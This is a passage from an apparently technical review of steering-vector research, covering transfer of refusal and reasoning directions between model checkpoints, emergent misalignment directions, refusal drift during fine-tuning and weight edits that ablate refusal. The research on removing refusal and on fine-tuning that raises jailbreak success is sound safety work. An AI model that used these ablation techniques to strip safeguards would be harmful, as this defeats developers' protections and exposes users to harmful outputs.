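| Llama base → Instruct | addition | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Llama base → Tülu SFT | ablation | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Llama base → Tülu SFT | addition | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Tülu SFT → Llama Instruct | ablation | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
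| Tülu SFT → Llama Instruct | addition | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gemma base → chat | ablation | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| Gemma base → chat | addition | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Qwen base → chat | ablation | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Qwen base → chat | addition | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Du and colleagues conclude that refusal directions have limited transfer from base to chat models. The Llama Instruct and Gemma rows support this conclusion, but the Qwen rows support it only partly. The researchers describe the Qwen transfer as unsuccessful too, yet ablating the base model's direction cut refusals from 85% to 13%, not far from the 4% reached with the chat model's own direction. Another exception is the Tülu model, where the Llama base direction induced an 85% refusal rate. They attribute this to that model's general readiness to refuse.

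The failures also have more than one possible cause. The Llama base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, and ablating its own direction reduced this only to 17%. A procedure that selects directions by their effect on refusal has few refusals to measure in such a model, so it may have picked a poor direction rather than one that the model stopped using after fine-tuning. The selected token position also differed, being fourth from the end of the prompt in the base model and last in Instruct, and so did the templates around the instruction. Du and colleagues found a very low cosine similarity between the base direction and the other two, but some of the difference may come from these choices. For addition, they used each vector at its original length, so a short base vector would have changed the recipient's activations less. Ablation does not depend on vector length, so the ablation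 results for Llama Instruct and Gemma are better evidence that transfer failed.

Tülu and Llama Instruct are separate fine-tunes of the same base model on different data, although Du and colleagues treat Tülu as an intermediate stage between base and Instruct. On Instruct, Tülu's refusal direction had 64% of the effect of Instruct's own direction under ablation and 98% under addition, whereas the base model's direction failed. The shared base model, similar training and the use of chat templates in testing both models could all have contributed to this transfer.

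Du and colleagues rely on Kissane and colleagues for results on transfer from the chat model to the base model. Together, the two studies' evidence for an asymmetry is strongest for Gemma 2 9B, where the chat direction controlled refusal in the base model but the base direction did little in the chat model. However, the studies used different prompts and selection procedures, and the asymmetry is much less clear in Qwen.

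Directions for truthfulness transferred far better in the same study. Du and colleagues fitted them on true and false statements about topics such as cities, translations and inventors, and tested each one on a topic left out of the fit. The Llama base model's direction classified the Instruct model's activations about as accurately as Instruct's own direction did; the difference ranged from −2.3 to +3.8 percentage points across six topics. To test steering, they measured how far the vector moved the model from one answer towards the other, as a share of the largest possible shift in probability. On statements about cities, Instruct's own direction scored 0.88 and the base model's scored 0.90. The two scores differed by at most 0.04 on any topic, and the results for Mistral 7B were similar.

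A base model can already judge whether a simple statement is true, so a fine-tuned model can inherit more of this ability than of refusal. But the truthfulness tests also made transfer easier. They gave every checkpoint the same prompt with worked examples and had it choose between "TRUE" and "FALSE", whereas the refusal tests used free text and different templates. The contrast between truthfulness and refusal is therefore partly due to the different experimental set-ups.

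### Trained reasoning vectors

Steering vectors can be trained instead of computed as a difference in means. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, freeze a model's weights and add one vector to the residual stream after each layer. They train these vectors, starting from zero, with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers to mathematics problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised mean accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 14.3% to 42.9%, compared with 43.8% from training all the weights.

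They then moved each full set of vectors to other models of the same family and size, layer by layer. The normalised gains were:

| Donor → recipient | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base → Instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Instruct → Base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Base → Math | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Math → Base | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
| Instruct → Math | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |
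| Math → Instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

Thirteen of the 14 transfers have a positive gain, and the median is 0.34. Sinii and colleagues take this to suggest that fine-tuning largely preserves the underlying directions. A median of about a third seems too low to support "largely", although the vectors clearly carry something that related models share.

The best transfer is from the 1.5B base model to its Instruct version, which scored 13.4% without vectors, 23.2% with the base model's vectors and 23.8% with its own. The worst is from the 7B Math model to 7B Instruct, where the normalised gain of −0.34 exaggerates the harm. The Math vectors lowered Instruct's score by one point, from 35.8% to 34.8%, while its own vectors raised it by only about three, to 38.9%. The normalised gain becomes unstable when the recipient's own vectors raise its score only slightly, so the raw scores should be reported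 beside it. Noise in the unsteered score also affects the gain. The 7B base model's unsteered score was 12.0% with a spread of 5.9 points, and this score is used to calculate the gain for every transfer to that model.

In all three families, the base model's vectors helped Instruct more than Instruct's vectors helped the base model, the reverse of the asymmetry for refusal. This may be because the base models had more to learn. The 1.5B base model scored 0.5% without vectors, so its vectors presumably had to enable it to produce usable answers at all. Instruct could already do this, so vectors trained on it didn't need to include that part.

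Transfer depended heavily on the prompt template. In the Llama runs shown in the table, both models received the same template. When Sinii and colleagues gave Instruct a different one, its accuracy was 11.7% with the base model's vectors, 11.8% with no vectors and 26.1% with its own. The gain fell from 0.74 to about zero, and transfer from Instruct to the base model disappeared as well. The models and the training method were the same in both cases, so a failed transfer between a base model and a chat model may be due more to the templates than to the weights.

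Part of what transfers may also be superficial. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector trained on only the last layer mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the end of each prompt, without steering, gave about 75% of the vector's gain in accuracy. The transferred sets contain vectors for every layer and do more than this, but a tendency to open answers in a certain way could transfer easily between models that share a vocabulary.

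In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) moved a difference-in-means vector between three reasoning models of 1.5 billion parameters. The vector was meant to make the models stop less often to recheck or change course. To build it, they compared activations at paragraphs that begin such a step with activations at ordinary paragraphs, in solutions written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They used keywords such as "wait" to find 541 candidate paragraphs, restarted the model ten times from the text before each one, and kept only the 36 places where it behaved the same way at least eight times. They also removed components linked to the content of the questions.

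Subtracting the resulting vector raised the source model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 60.8% to 78.4%. Subtracting the same vector raised accuracy from 66.2% to 81.6% in Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B and from 72.6% to 81.2% in DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview. A vector built from all the keyword matches transferred less well, with gains of 10.4 and 2.6 points instead of 15.4 and 8.6. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the transfer to a common architecture and similar training data. The models also have a closer connection, because developers made both Nemotron and DeepScaleR by training the source model further with reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows that a vector fitted before this extra training still worked after it.

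How much of the possible effect survived is unknown, because the normalised gain requires a vector fitted on the recipient, and nobody fitted one for either recipient. Measuring accuracy also favours any vector that shortens answers, because all models had a limit of 4,096 tokens and long reasoning can hit that limit before it reaches an answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the unsteered source model solved only 18.2% of the problems. The vector reduced rechecking in both recipients and made their answers 23% to 31% shorter, so its control over rechecking transferred. The accuracy gains are weaker evidence that it improves reasoning itself.

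### The same behaviour learned from different data

Two fine-tunes of one model can learn the same behaviour from unrelated examples. The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice or insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to questions on other subjects. If all such models used one direction, a researcher could fit it on one and use it on the rest. Soligo, Turner and colleagues made this claim in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and reported cosines mostly above 0.8 between the directions from models trained on different datasets.

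Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found similar agreement in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Versions trained separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice had directions with a cosine similarity of 0.90, against 0.11 for a control comparison. At a coarser level, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads by their contribution to a misalignment direction in three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Three of the five highest-ranked positions were the same in every model. The paper treats whether those heads do the same job as a separate question.

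Bad advice on medicine, money and sport differs in content but has much the same form, in which a user asks for advice and the model gives it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) varied the form in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. For example, they rewrote medical advice as code-completion tasks, with the same bad advice inside a function. They then compared the directions from the resulting models. The figures below are averages over layers.

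| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | medical advice and aesthetic tastes as code | −0.12 |

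Two "medical" models that differed only in the format of their training data had a similarity of 0.46, well below the 0.80 between two models trained on conversational data, one on medical advice and the other on odd tastes. The convergence that Soligo and colleagues and Nadaf observed therefore seems to hold within a group of similar datasets, and may be due as much to their shared format as to misalignment.

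Li and colleagues also tested transfer causally, by ablating directions in an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. The model gave misaligned but coherent answers 4.5% of the time without ablation, 1.3% with its own direction ablated, and 15.3% with the insecure-code model's direction ablated, a normalised gain of −3.4. The increase is odd because ablation ignores a direction's sign and the two directions were almost perpendicular on average, so removing the insecure-code direction should have left most of the medical direction intact. It must have disturbed something else that suppressed misalignment or kept the answers coherent enough to count. Ablating a random direction at the same layer would have shown whether the effect was specific to the insecure-code direction, but the comparison did not include this control. The result still shows that a misalignment direction from one fine-tune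 can be useless or harmful when ablated in a sibling model.

Nadaf's main experiment uses directions that exist before harmful training. He had the unmodified Qwen model read the same answers after two different introductions, one presenting the speaker as dangerously reckless and one as careful. The differences in activation defined a small subspace of four directions for each subject area. Projecting this subspace out of the activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful data reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Adding the subspace's content to the unmodified model produced misaligned answers, up to 45.4% at the highest strength.

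The later training therefore depended on directions already present in the earlier checkpoint. Here the subspace was unavailable while the model was learning, whereas fitting a direction before training and ablating it afterwards leaves the subspace available during training. The intervention stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data as well as the unwanted generalisation. Nadaf also tried three different weight edits to remove the disposition after training, but none removed it. Changing the finished model was evidently harder than preventing the change, at least by editing weights.

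### Moving a direction between separately trained models

If the two models do not share coordinates, a researcher needs a map from the donor's activations to the recipient's. The usual first step is to run both models on the same prompts and record a pair of activations, h_A and h_B, for each prompt. Different models can split text into different tokens, so the end of the prompt is a convenient place to read activations. The researcher must also decide which layers correspond. The method below applies standard linear algebra to steering directions.

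The most restrictive map is a signed permutation, which reorders the entries of the stream and flips the sign of some of them. It would be enough if both models used the same features, each in its own entry, and the entries differed only in their order and sign. To find the map, one computes the correlation between every entry of A and every entry of B over the prompts, then picks the one-to-one matching with the largest total absolute correlation. Such a narrow map is worth considering because common training algorithms adjust each weight separately, which can favour solutions that line up with single entries. But if the models differ by a general rotation, each entry of A is spread over many entries of B, and no matching can recover the relation.

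An orthogonal map allows any rotation or reflection between two streams of equal width. Let the rows of X_A and X_B be the paired activations, each with its model's mean subtracted. The map R that minimises the squared error of X_A R − X_B comes from a singular value decomposition:

X_Aᵀ X_B = U S Vᵀ, R = U Vᵀ

In this notation a direction v_A, written as a row, becomes v_A R in the recipient. Its length stays the same, so the map cannot correct for a recipient whose activations are larger. An affine map can do this and also connects streams of different widths. It has the form

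h_B ≈ M h_A + b

and the constant b drops out of a difference between two means, so the mapped direction is M v_A. The extra freedom comes at a price. For two streams of 4,096 entries, M has almost 17 million coefficients, and a fit on a few hundred prompts can reproduce those prompts exactly and still fail on others.

Such a fit can also produce a false success. Suppose the prompts used to learn the map include the harmful and harmless prompts used to fit v_A. If the map reproduces B's activations on those prompts exactly, averaging over each class gives M v_A = v_B, the direction obtained by fitting on B directly. The transfer would look perfect, but the experiment would only have refitted the direction using B's activations. To avoid this, one can learn the map from prompts unrelated to the behaviour and keep the harmful ones for the test.

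Anchor prompts avoid an explicit map between coordinates. Instead of its entries, one describes a direction by its dot products with the activations of k chosen prompts, again with the mean subtracted. A rotation leaves these numbers unchanged, so they mean the same thing in both models if the models differ only by a rotation. If the rows of A_A and A_B are the anchors' activations in the two models, the shortest vector in B with the same dot products is

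v_B = A_Bᵀ (A_B A_Bᵀ)⁻¹ A_A v_A

provided that no anchor is a combination of the others. When B really is a rotated copy of A, this formula returns the correct rotated direction, but only for the part of v_A that lies in the space spanned by the anchors. If that part holds a quarter of the squared length of v_A, the recovered vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the right answer. A few hundred anchors on general topics could therefore miss much of a refusal direction, whereas anchors chosen from harmful and harmless prompts would capture it but bring back the risk of refitting.

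## How further training moves a direction

A direction fitted on one checkpoint can become out of date after further training, even if the new data are unrelated to the behaviour it steers. Researchers call this drift, but they use the word for several different measurements.

### Rotation, remaining effect and projection shift

As before, v_A is a refusal direction fitted on checkpoint A, and v_B is the one refitted on a later checkpoint B.

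Rotation is the change in orientation, measured by the cosine between v_A and v_B.

The remaining effect is the share of v_A's effect on behaviour that survives the training:

remaining effect = (change in refusals from using v_A on B) / (change in refusals from using v_A on A)

Unlike the normalised gain, it compares the old direction with its own earlier performance and does not require v_B.

The projection shift is the distance that prompts have moved along the old direction. With r̂_A for v_A scaled to length one, it is the average over a fixed set of prompts x of

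r̂_A · h_B(x) − r̂_A · h_A(x)

Each of these can change while the other two stay the same. For example, suppose a model's residual stream has only two entries. In checkpoint A, the mean activation is (0, 0) for harmless prompts and (4, 0) for harmful prompts, and the model refuses when the first entry is above 2. The table shows three ways training could change this model.

| What training changes | Harmless mean | Harmful mean | Model refuses when | Cosine | Remaining effect | Projection shift |
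|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts gain a second entry | (0, 0) | (4, 4) | first entry > 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| Later layers stop using the first entry | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | never | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All prompts move along the first entry | (3, 0) | (7, 0) | first entry > 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In the first row, the refitted direction has turned by 45 degrees, but refusal still depends only on the first entry, so ablating the old direction works as before. In the second row, the activations are the same as in checkpoint A, and only how the model uses them has changed. In the third row, the threshold has moved together with the prompts. If both had moved by −3 instead, the threshold would be −1. Ablation sets the first entry to zero, which is above that threshold, so the model would refuse harmless prompts as well. A projection shift can therefore change what ablation does even when the direction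 has not turned.

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) reports a similar result in a real model, where directions with high cosine similarity differed in effect. Labunets fitted a refusal direction on each of several public checkpoints from different stages of OLMo-2 1B's training. From the supervised fine-tune onwards, each checkpoint's direction was closely aligned with the final model's, and every checkpoint refused nearly all of 60 harmful prompts. Yet ablation reduced refusals much less in the supervised checkpoint than in the three that followed it.

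### Drift during instruction tuning

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tracked how the refusal direction rotated as they fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They trained on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 general dialogues, none of it intended to weaken refusal. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. At several points during ten passes through the data, they refitted the direction at every layer and computed its cosine with the original.

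The direction kept moving away from its starting point in all three models, and moved most in the first epoch. In the two Llama models, the cosine tended to fall further in deeper layers. In Qwen2 it fell most in the middle layers, although the deep layers also drifted strongly. The paper doesn't compare these cosines with a noise ceiling, but sampling noise would not make a direction move steadily further from its starting point.

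The models also became much less safe. Du, Fan and colleagues tested them on two sets of plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get past refusal. In Llama-2, the average success rate of these attacks rose from 6% to 61%. To find out whether drift was a cause, they added a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = prediction loss + α · Σ |r̂ · h_now − r̂ · h_start|

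The sum runs over all layers and all tokens of the training answers. r̂ is the layer's original refusal direction, h_now is the current activation, and h_start is the original model's activation on the same text. A larger α keeps the activations' components along r̂ closer to their original values.

This formula penalises projection shift, although the researchers measure drift by rotation. It would not penalise a change like the one in the first row of the example. In practice, the penalty also reduced rotation, especially in the deeper layers.

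A strong penalty throughout training made the models safer but reduced what they learned from the reasoning problems, so Du, Fan and colleagues also tried applying it for only the first few epochs, followed by ordinary training. In a further version, they added 1,000 safety-related examples because ordinary training prompts are nearly all harmless, and the penalty would otherwise hold only the harmless side in place. The table gives average attack success rates.

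| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Light penalty throughout | Strong penalty early | Strong penalty early, with safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 28.8% | 20.5% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3 8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 62.7% | 37.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 36.3% | 33.5% | 17.6% |

In every version shown, accuracy on the reasoning problems stayed within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning. The safety examples account for part of the improvement in the last column. On Llama-2, adding them without any penalty lowered attack success to 35.3%. Penalising only the last layer helped less than penalising all layers, leaving attack success at 48.3% in Llama-2 and 69.7% in Llama-3.

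The results support the claim that drift contributes to the loss of refusal, at least in Llama-2 and Qwen2, though the light penalty achieved little in Llama-3. Penalising drift also keeps the activations closer to their original values in general, which might preserve safety for reasons unrelated to the refusal direction. Applying an equally strong penalty along random directions would show how much of the benefit is specific to refusal.

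### Three kinds of training compared

Nguyen and colleagues asked whether the training method affects the final refusal direction. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with each of three methods. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The second, reasoning-augmented fine-tuning, uses answers that begin with reasoning about whether the request is safe. The third, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), trains the model to favour the better of two answers.

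Both forms of supervised training used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety-related ones. ORPO needs a rejected answer for every prompt, so it used a different set of 11,179 prompts. The comparison with ORPO therefore cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the data, although Nguyen and colleagues describe the training data as matched.

Each direction was fitted on 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Training turned every direction away from the base model's, and the supervised, ORPO and reasoning-trained directions also differed from one another. In all three models, the supervised and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than either was to the reasoning-trained direction. In Gemma, all three directions partly converged again in layers 13 to 21, after which the cosine between the supervised and ORPO directions declined slowly from 0.8 to 0.72. In Qwen,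 only the supervised and ORPO directions converged again, and convergence was weakest in Llama.

Refitting the directions on resampled prompts gave cosines above 0.9 in most cases, but only 0.7 to 0.8 in the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen models. Resampled sets share many prompts, so independent fits would agree less well. Even so, noise alone probably doesn't explain the cosine of 0.72 in Gemma. Low cosines in the earlier Qwen layers are harder to interpret.

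The length of the reasoning-trained direction also varied differently across layers. In Llama and Qwen, the supervised and ORPO directions were longest relative to the activations from about layer 22 to the high 20s and then shrank, while the reasoning-trained direction grew gradually through the network. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that training on reasoning produces a distinct refusal mechanism.

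Timing may explain part of the difference. The reasoning-trained Gemma and Qwen models begin their answers to both harmful and harmless requests with a block of reasoning, so they do not yet have to refuse or comply at the end of the prompt, where researchers usually read the activations. But the reasoning-trained Llama model did not always write such a block before refusing a plainly harmful request, and its direction also differed, so timing is unlikely to explain everything.

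Nguyen and colleagues then steered each checkpoint towards refusal with its own direction. The table shows the share of jailbreak prompts that received a harmful answer, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Each cell gives the value without steering and the value at the greatest strength tested. For most checkpoints, they steered the layers where the direction is longest relative to the activations.

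| Model | Training | Harmful answers | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | supervised | 43.2% → 35.2% | 52.5% → 53.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | reasoning | 36.0% → 17.2% | 43.0% → 42.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | ORPO | 3.2% → 2.8% | 45.0% → 47.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | supervised | 32.8% → 5.6% | 59.0% → 30.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | reasoning | 32.4% → 30.8% | 64.5% → 59.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | ORPO | 16.4% → 7.6% | 49.5% → 34.0% |

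In Gemma, steering worked best on the reasoning-trained model, but in Qwen it worked worst on that model, so the architecture mattered at least as much as the kind of training. Llama could not be steered usefully after any of the three kinds of training, because its MMLU accuracy fell to between 0% and 4% at half the maximum steering strength. The ORPO version of Gemma already gave few harmful answers, but it refused 31.6% of harmless prompts that look risky. Steering it away from refusal reduced this to 20.4% and raised harmful answers only from 3.2% to 4.0%.

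Steering Qwen at the layers with the largest measured effect on refusal, instead of those with the longest direction, preserved its general knowledge. With this choice of layers, harmful answers from the supervised version fell from 31.2% to 20.4%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that steering works better where the direction is longest. But they define the vector they add as the fitted direction divided by the layer's average activation norm, so its length differs between layers. At the same coefficient, the layers with the longest directions by this measure therefore also have the largest vectors added to them.

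Differences of a few points mean little, because each figure comes from a single run and the Qwen ORPO model scored 49.5% on MMLU in one unsteered run and 57.0% in another. The experiment also doesn't measure the remaining effect of an earlier direction, since every checkpoint received its own refitted one.

### How the wording of refusals affects their geometry

Labunets traces part of the refusal direction to the way refusals begin. Suppose the answer in a training example starts with the token t. At the final layer, the gradient of the loss on that token is

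g = −w_t + Σ p_k w_k

where w_k is the model's output vector for token k and p_k is the probability it currently gives that token. Training moves the activation roughly against the gradient, and so towards w_t. If every refusal in the data starts with "I", the activations for all harmful prompts receive a push towards the same vector. If refusals start in many different ways, the pushes spread over several directions.

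Labunets measures this spread by the stable rank of a matrix, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The stable rank is 1 when all rows are parallel and rises as they spread out. For the matrix that records the first token of each training refusal, it is exactly 1 divided by the share of refusals that start with the most common token. It is therefore 1 if all refusals start with the same token and 16 if they are split evenly among sixteen first tokens.

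To test the idea, Labunets fine-tuned the final OLMo-2 1B model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, with refusals that began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different tokens. Labunets compared the first checkpoint from each run to refuse at least 60% of the questions, so that the refusal rates were comparable. With more opening tokens, the refusal activations had a higher stable rank, and ablating a single direction removed fewer refusals. Harmful prompts in the unmodified model showed the same association, though the change in refusals was slight.

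The evidence comes from one model with a billion parameters and a small training set. It also covers the ablation of only one direction, so removing several might still stop the refusals. If the result holds more widely, a later fine-tune could rotate the refusal direction by changing how refusals are worded, even if the model still refuses the same requests. The result would also help explain the reasoning-trained models of Nguyen and colleagues, because when harmful and harmless requests lead to the same first token, the loss on that token does not train the model to separate them.

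### Fine-tuning after steering is built into the weights

Researchers normally ablate the refusal direction while the model is running, but they can also edit the weights so that the layers no longer write anything along it. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), Glass, Tucker and colleagues edited five instruction-tuned models this way and then trained all their weights further. They removed the direction completely from three Llama models and reduced it in Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B by amounts that varied between layers.

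One set of runs used supervised fine-tuning on about 262,000 general instructions, of which roughly 260 (0.1%) were refusals. The other used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a reward model that gave harmful answers low scores. The table shows refusal rates on 100 harmful prompts.

| Model | Original | After the edit | Edit, then supervised | Edit, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
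| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 |

On average, the edit lost 69% of its effect under supervised fine-tuning and 2% under RLHF. Glass and colleagues warn that this is not a fair comparison of the two methods, because the data differed and the supervised runs had more than twice as many training steps and a learning rate ten times as high. They attribute the losses to how strongly the training favoured refusal. A second edit, which made answers shorter, kept 73% of its effect on average under supervised fine-tuning. This fits their explanation fairly well, because the supervised data contained little that opposed the edit. But the model also matters, since the second edit survived fully in the three Llama models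 and disappeared in SOLAR.

The 69% figure is measured against the original model. Supervised fine-tuning also raised the average refusal rate of unedited models, from 0.90 to 0.94. After fine-tuning, the edited models' refusal rate was still 0.33 lower than that of the unedited models, which is about 39% of the initial difference of 0.84. In SOLAR, where the edit seems to have lost all its effect, the fine-tuned model's refusal rate was 0.62 with the edit and 0.79 without it.

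The weight edit remained almost intact. Glass and colleagues measured how strongly the edited matrices write along the old direction. Training had restored an average of 0.4% of what the edit removed, and always less than 2%. Training changed the weights about three times as much along this direction as along a random one, but in the fully edited models these changes had a cosine of only 0.071 with the pattern the edit had removed. The amount of restored weight did not significantly predict how far refusal recovered.

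The two-entry example shows how refusal can return in this way. Suppose the refusal direction, fitted at one layer, is (1, 0), but in a later layer the harmful mean is (4, 1) and the harmless mean is (0, 0). The model originally uses only the first entry to decide whether to refuse. After the edit, the later layer's means are (0, 1) and (0, 0), so the model stops refusing even though the second entry still distinguishes the two groups. A few hundred refusals in the training data could teach the remaining layers to use the second entry. The first entry stays at zero, and nothing in the training specifically rewards restoring it. A direction refitted at this later layer would be (0, 1), perpendicular to the old one, and ablating the old direction again would do nothing.

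Glass and colleagues expect something similar in their models, but they did not test whether steering along the old direction still works or trace how refusal came back. They also measured weights, and a weight change that is small overall can have a larger effect on particular inputs, such as harmful prompts. Measuring activations along the old direction would check this more directly.

Their result also doesn't show how quickly an ordinary steering vector goes out of date, because ordinary fine-tuning leaves the original direction available. The edit blocked that direction throughout training, much as in Nadaf's experiment on harmful fine-tuning, so a model could relearn refusal only in another way.

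### Whether fine-tuning creates new features

A model that starts to refuse after fine-tuning might be using features it already had or new ones. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active. They study features with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large fixed collection. Their collection had 65,536 directions, of which 100 could be active at a time.

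This gives a simple account of rotation. If f_i is the direction of feature i and d_i is how much more active the feature is on harmful than on harmless prompts, the refusal direction is approximately

v = d₁f₁ + d₂f₂ + …

Fine-tuning can turn v by changing the amounts d_i even if every f_i stays the same. In the first row of the earlier table, for instance, the second feature becomes active on harmful prompts and v turns by 45 degrees.

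Galichin and colleagues trained autoencoders on six base models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and applied them to the chat versions. The share of variance that the autoencoders failed to explain rose by about 5% when they switched to chat data and by another 2% to 3% when they switched to the chat model. This could just mean that the two models have nearly identical activations, so the researchers looked at tokens where the cosine between the base and chat activations was below 0.9 (13% to 17% of all tokens). Even there, the reconstruction error was only 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two activations. The sets of active features shared only 10% to 50% of their combined members.

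For refusal in Gemma-2-2B, the best combination of 64 base-model features had a cosine of 0.51 with the chat model's refusal direction. These were the features whose activity in the chat model rose most on harmful prompts. Ablating the combination in the chat model reduced the share of safe answers from 1.0 to about 0.1, as much as ablating the refusal direction itself, and adding it made the model refuse about half of the harmless prompts. Choosing the features by their activity in the base model instead gave a cosine of 0.34, and ablation then reduced the share of safe answers only to about 0.7. The two selections had only five features in common.

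So the chat model's refusals depend at least partly on directions that an autoencoder had already found in the base model, though some features may also be new. At a cosine of 0.51, about three quarters of the refusal direction's squared length lies outside the combination of 64 features. Galichin and colleagues also cite researchers who trained one autoencoder on both versions of a model and found features specific to the fine-tuned one, including some for apologies and tool use. The base and chat models received different prompt formats and the activations came from different tokens, which also weakens the comparison between the two selections. Some features that seem to have changed their role may only be responding to the chat template.

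## Comparing refusal and caution directions fitted on different datasets

Researchers who fit a refusal direction on the same checkpoint can get different vectors if they use different prompts. The vectors may capture different kinds of refusal, or they may differ only because the datasets differ in other ways.

### What a dataset contrast contains

Since a difference in means is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, an attribute such as topic or length contributes whenever its average differs between the two sets of prompts, even if it has nothing to do with refusal. The harmful prompts may cover different topics from the harmless ones, or be commands where the harmless ones are questions. The two sets may also differ in register, with casual messages in one and textbook exercises in the other. They differ in harmfulness by design, and usually also in whether the model refuses.

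Joad and colleagues checked whether topic could explain the differences between their 11 categories of refusal. They had a language model label the topic of every prompt and grouped the labels into 18 areas. No area accounted for more than 12% of the prompts, and politics and law appeared in every category, so they conclude that topic alone does not separate the categories. But a difference in means depends on how often each topic appears, and two categories can cover the same topics in very different proportions.

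Joad and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the 32 prompts behind a direction, keeping the topic but inviting another kind of refusal. In one case, safety prompts became requests beyond the model's abilities. When they steered Gemma-2-9B with the resulting direction, refusals citing the model's limitations rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three rewrites towards safety raised safety-style refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33, and two other rewrites did not produce the intended style. Only the first increase is large, and its baseline is no steering rather than the original direction. Neither experiment measured register, so register remains a plausible confound with no direct evidence for or against it.

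Harmfulness and the model's decision to refuse are easier to separate. Joad and colleagues sort prompts by whether they are harmful and whether the model refused them. The usual refusal direction contrasts refused harmful prompts with answered benign ones, so harmfulness and the decision change together. In Gemma-2-9B, they also fitted a direction that contrasts wrongly refused benign prompts with answered benign ones, where only the decision should change. Its cosine with the usual direction was about 0.10.

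Noise cannot explain such a low cosine, because the two directions' split-half cosines of 0.77 and 0.92 would still allow a cosine of about 0.84 between them. Both directions also use answered benign prompts as controls, which alone could have produced a cosine of about 0.5. Gemma's usual refusal direction therefore seems to reflect the harmfulness of the request more than the decision to refuse.

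However, wrongly refused prompts are a mixed group. The classifier that Joad and colleagues use counts some requests for clarification as refusals, such as when a user asked where to take a friend for dinner and the model asked what the friend likes. They also fitted a direction on 23 wrongly refused prompts from XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless prompts with alarming wording. This direction had a cosine of 0.53 with the usual refusal direction from another dataset but only 0.15 with the wrong-refusal direction from that dataset, so "wrongly refused" evidently means different things in the two datasets.

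### Cosines between eleven categories of refusal

Joad and colleagues took their categories from four benchmarks. A general safety category came from WildGuardMix, and hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice came from SorryBench. A second safety category came from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply carry out, as did categories for incomplete requests, questions with no definite answer, requests beyond the model's abilities, and requests that treat the model as a person. The last category came from XSTest. Joad and colleagues fitted directions in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B, but reported the full set of cosines only for Gemma.

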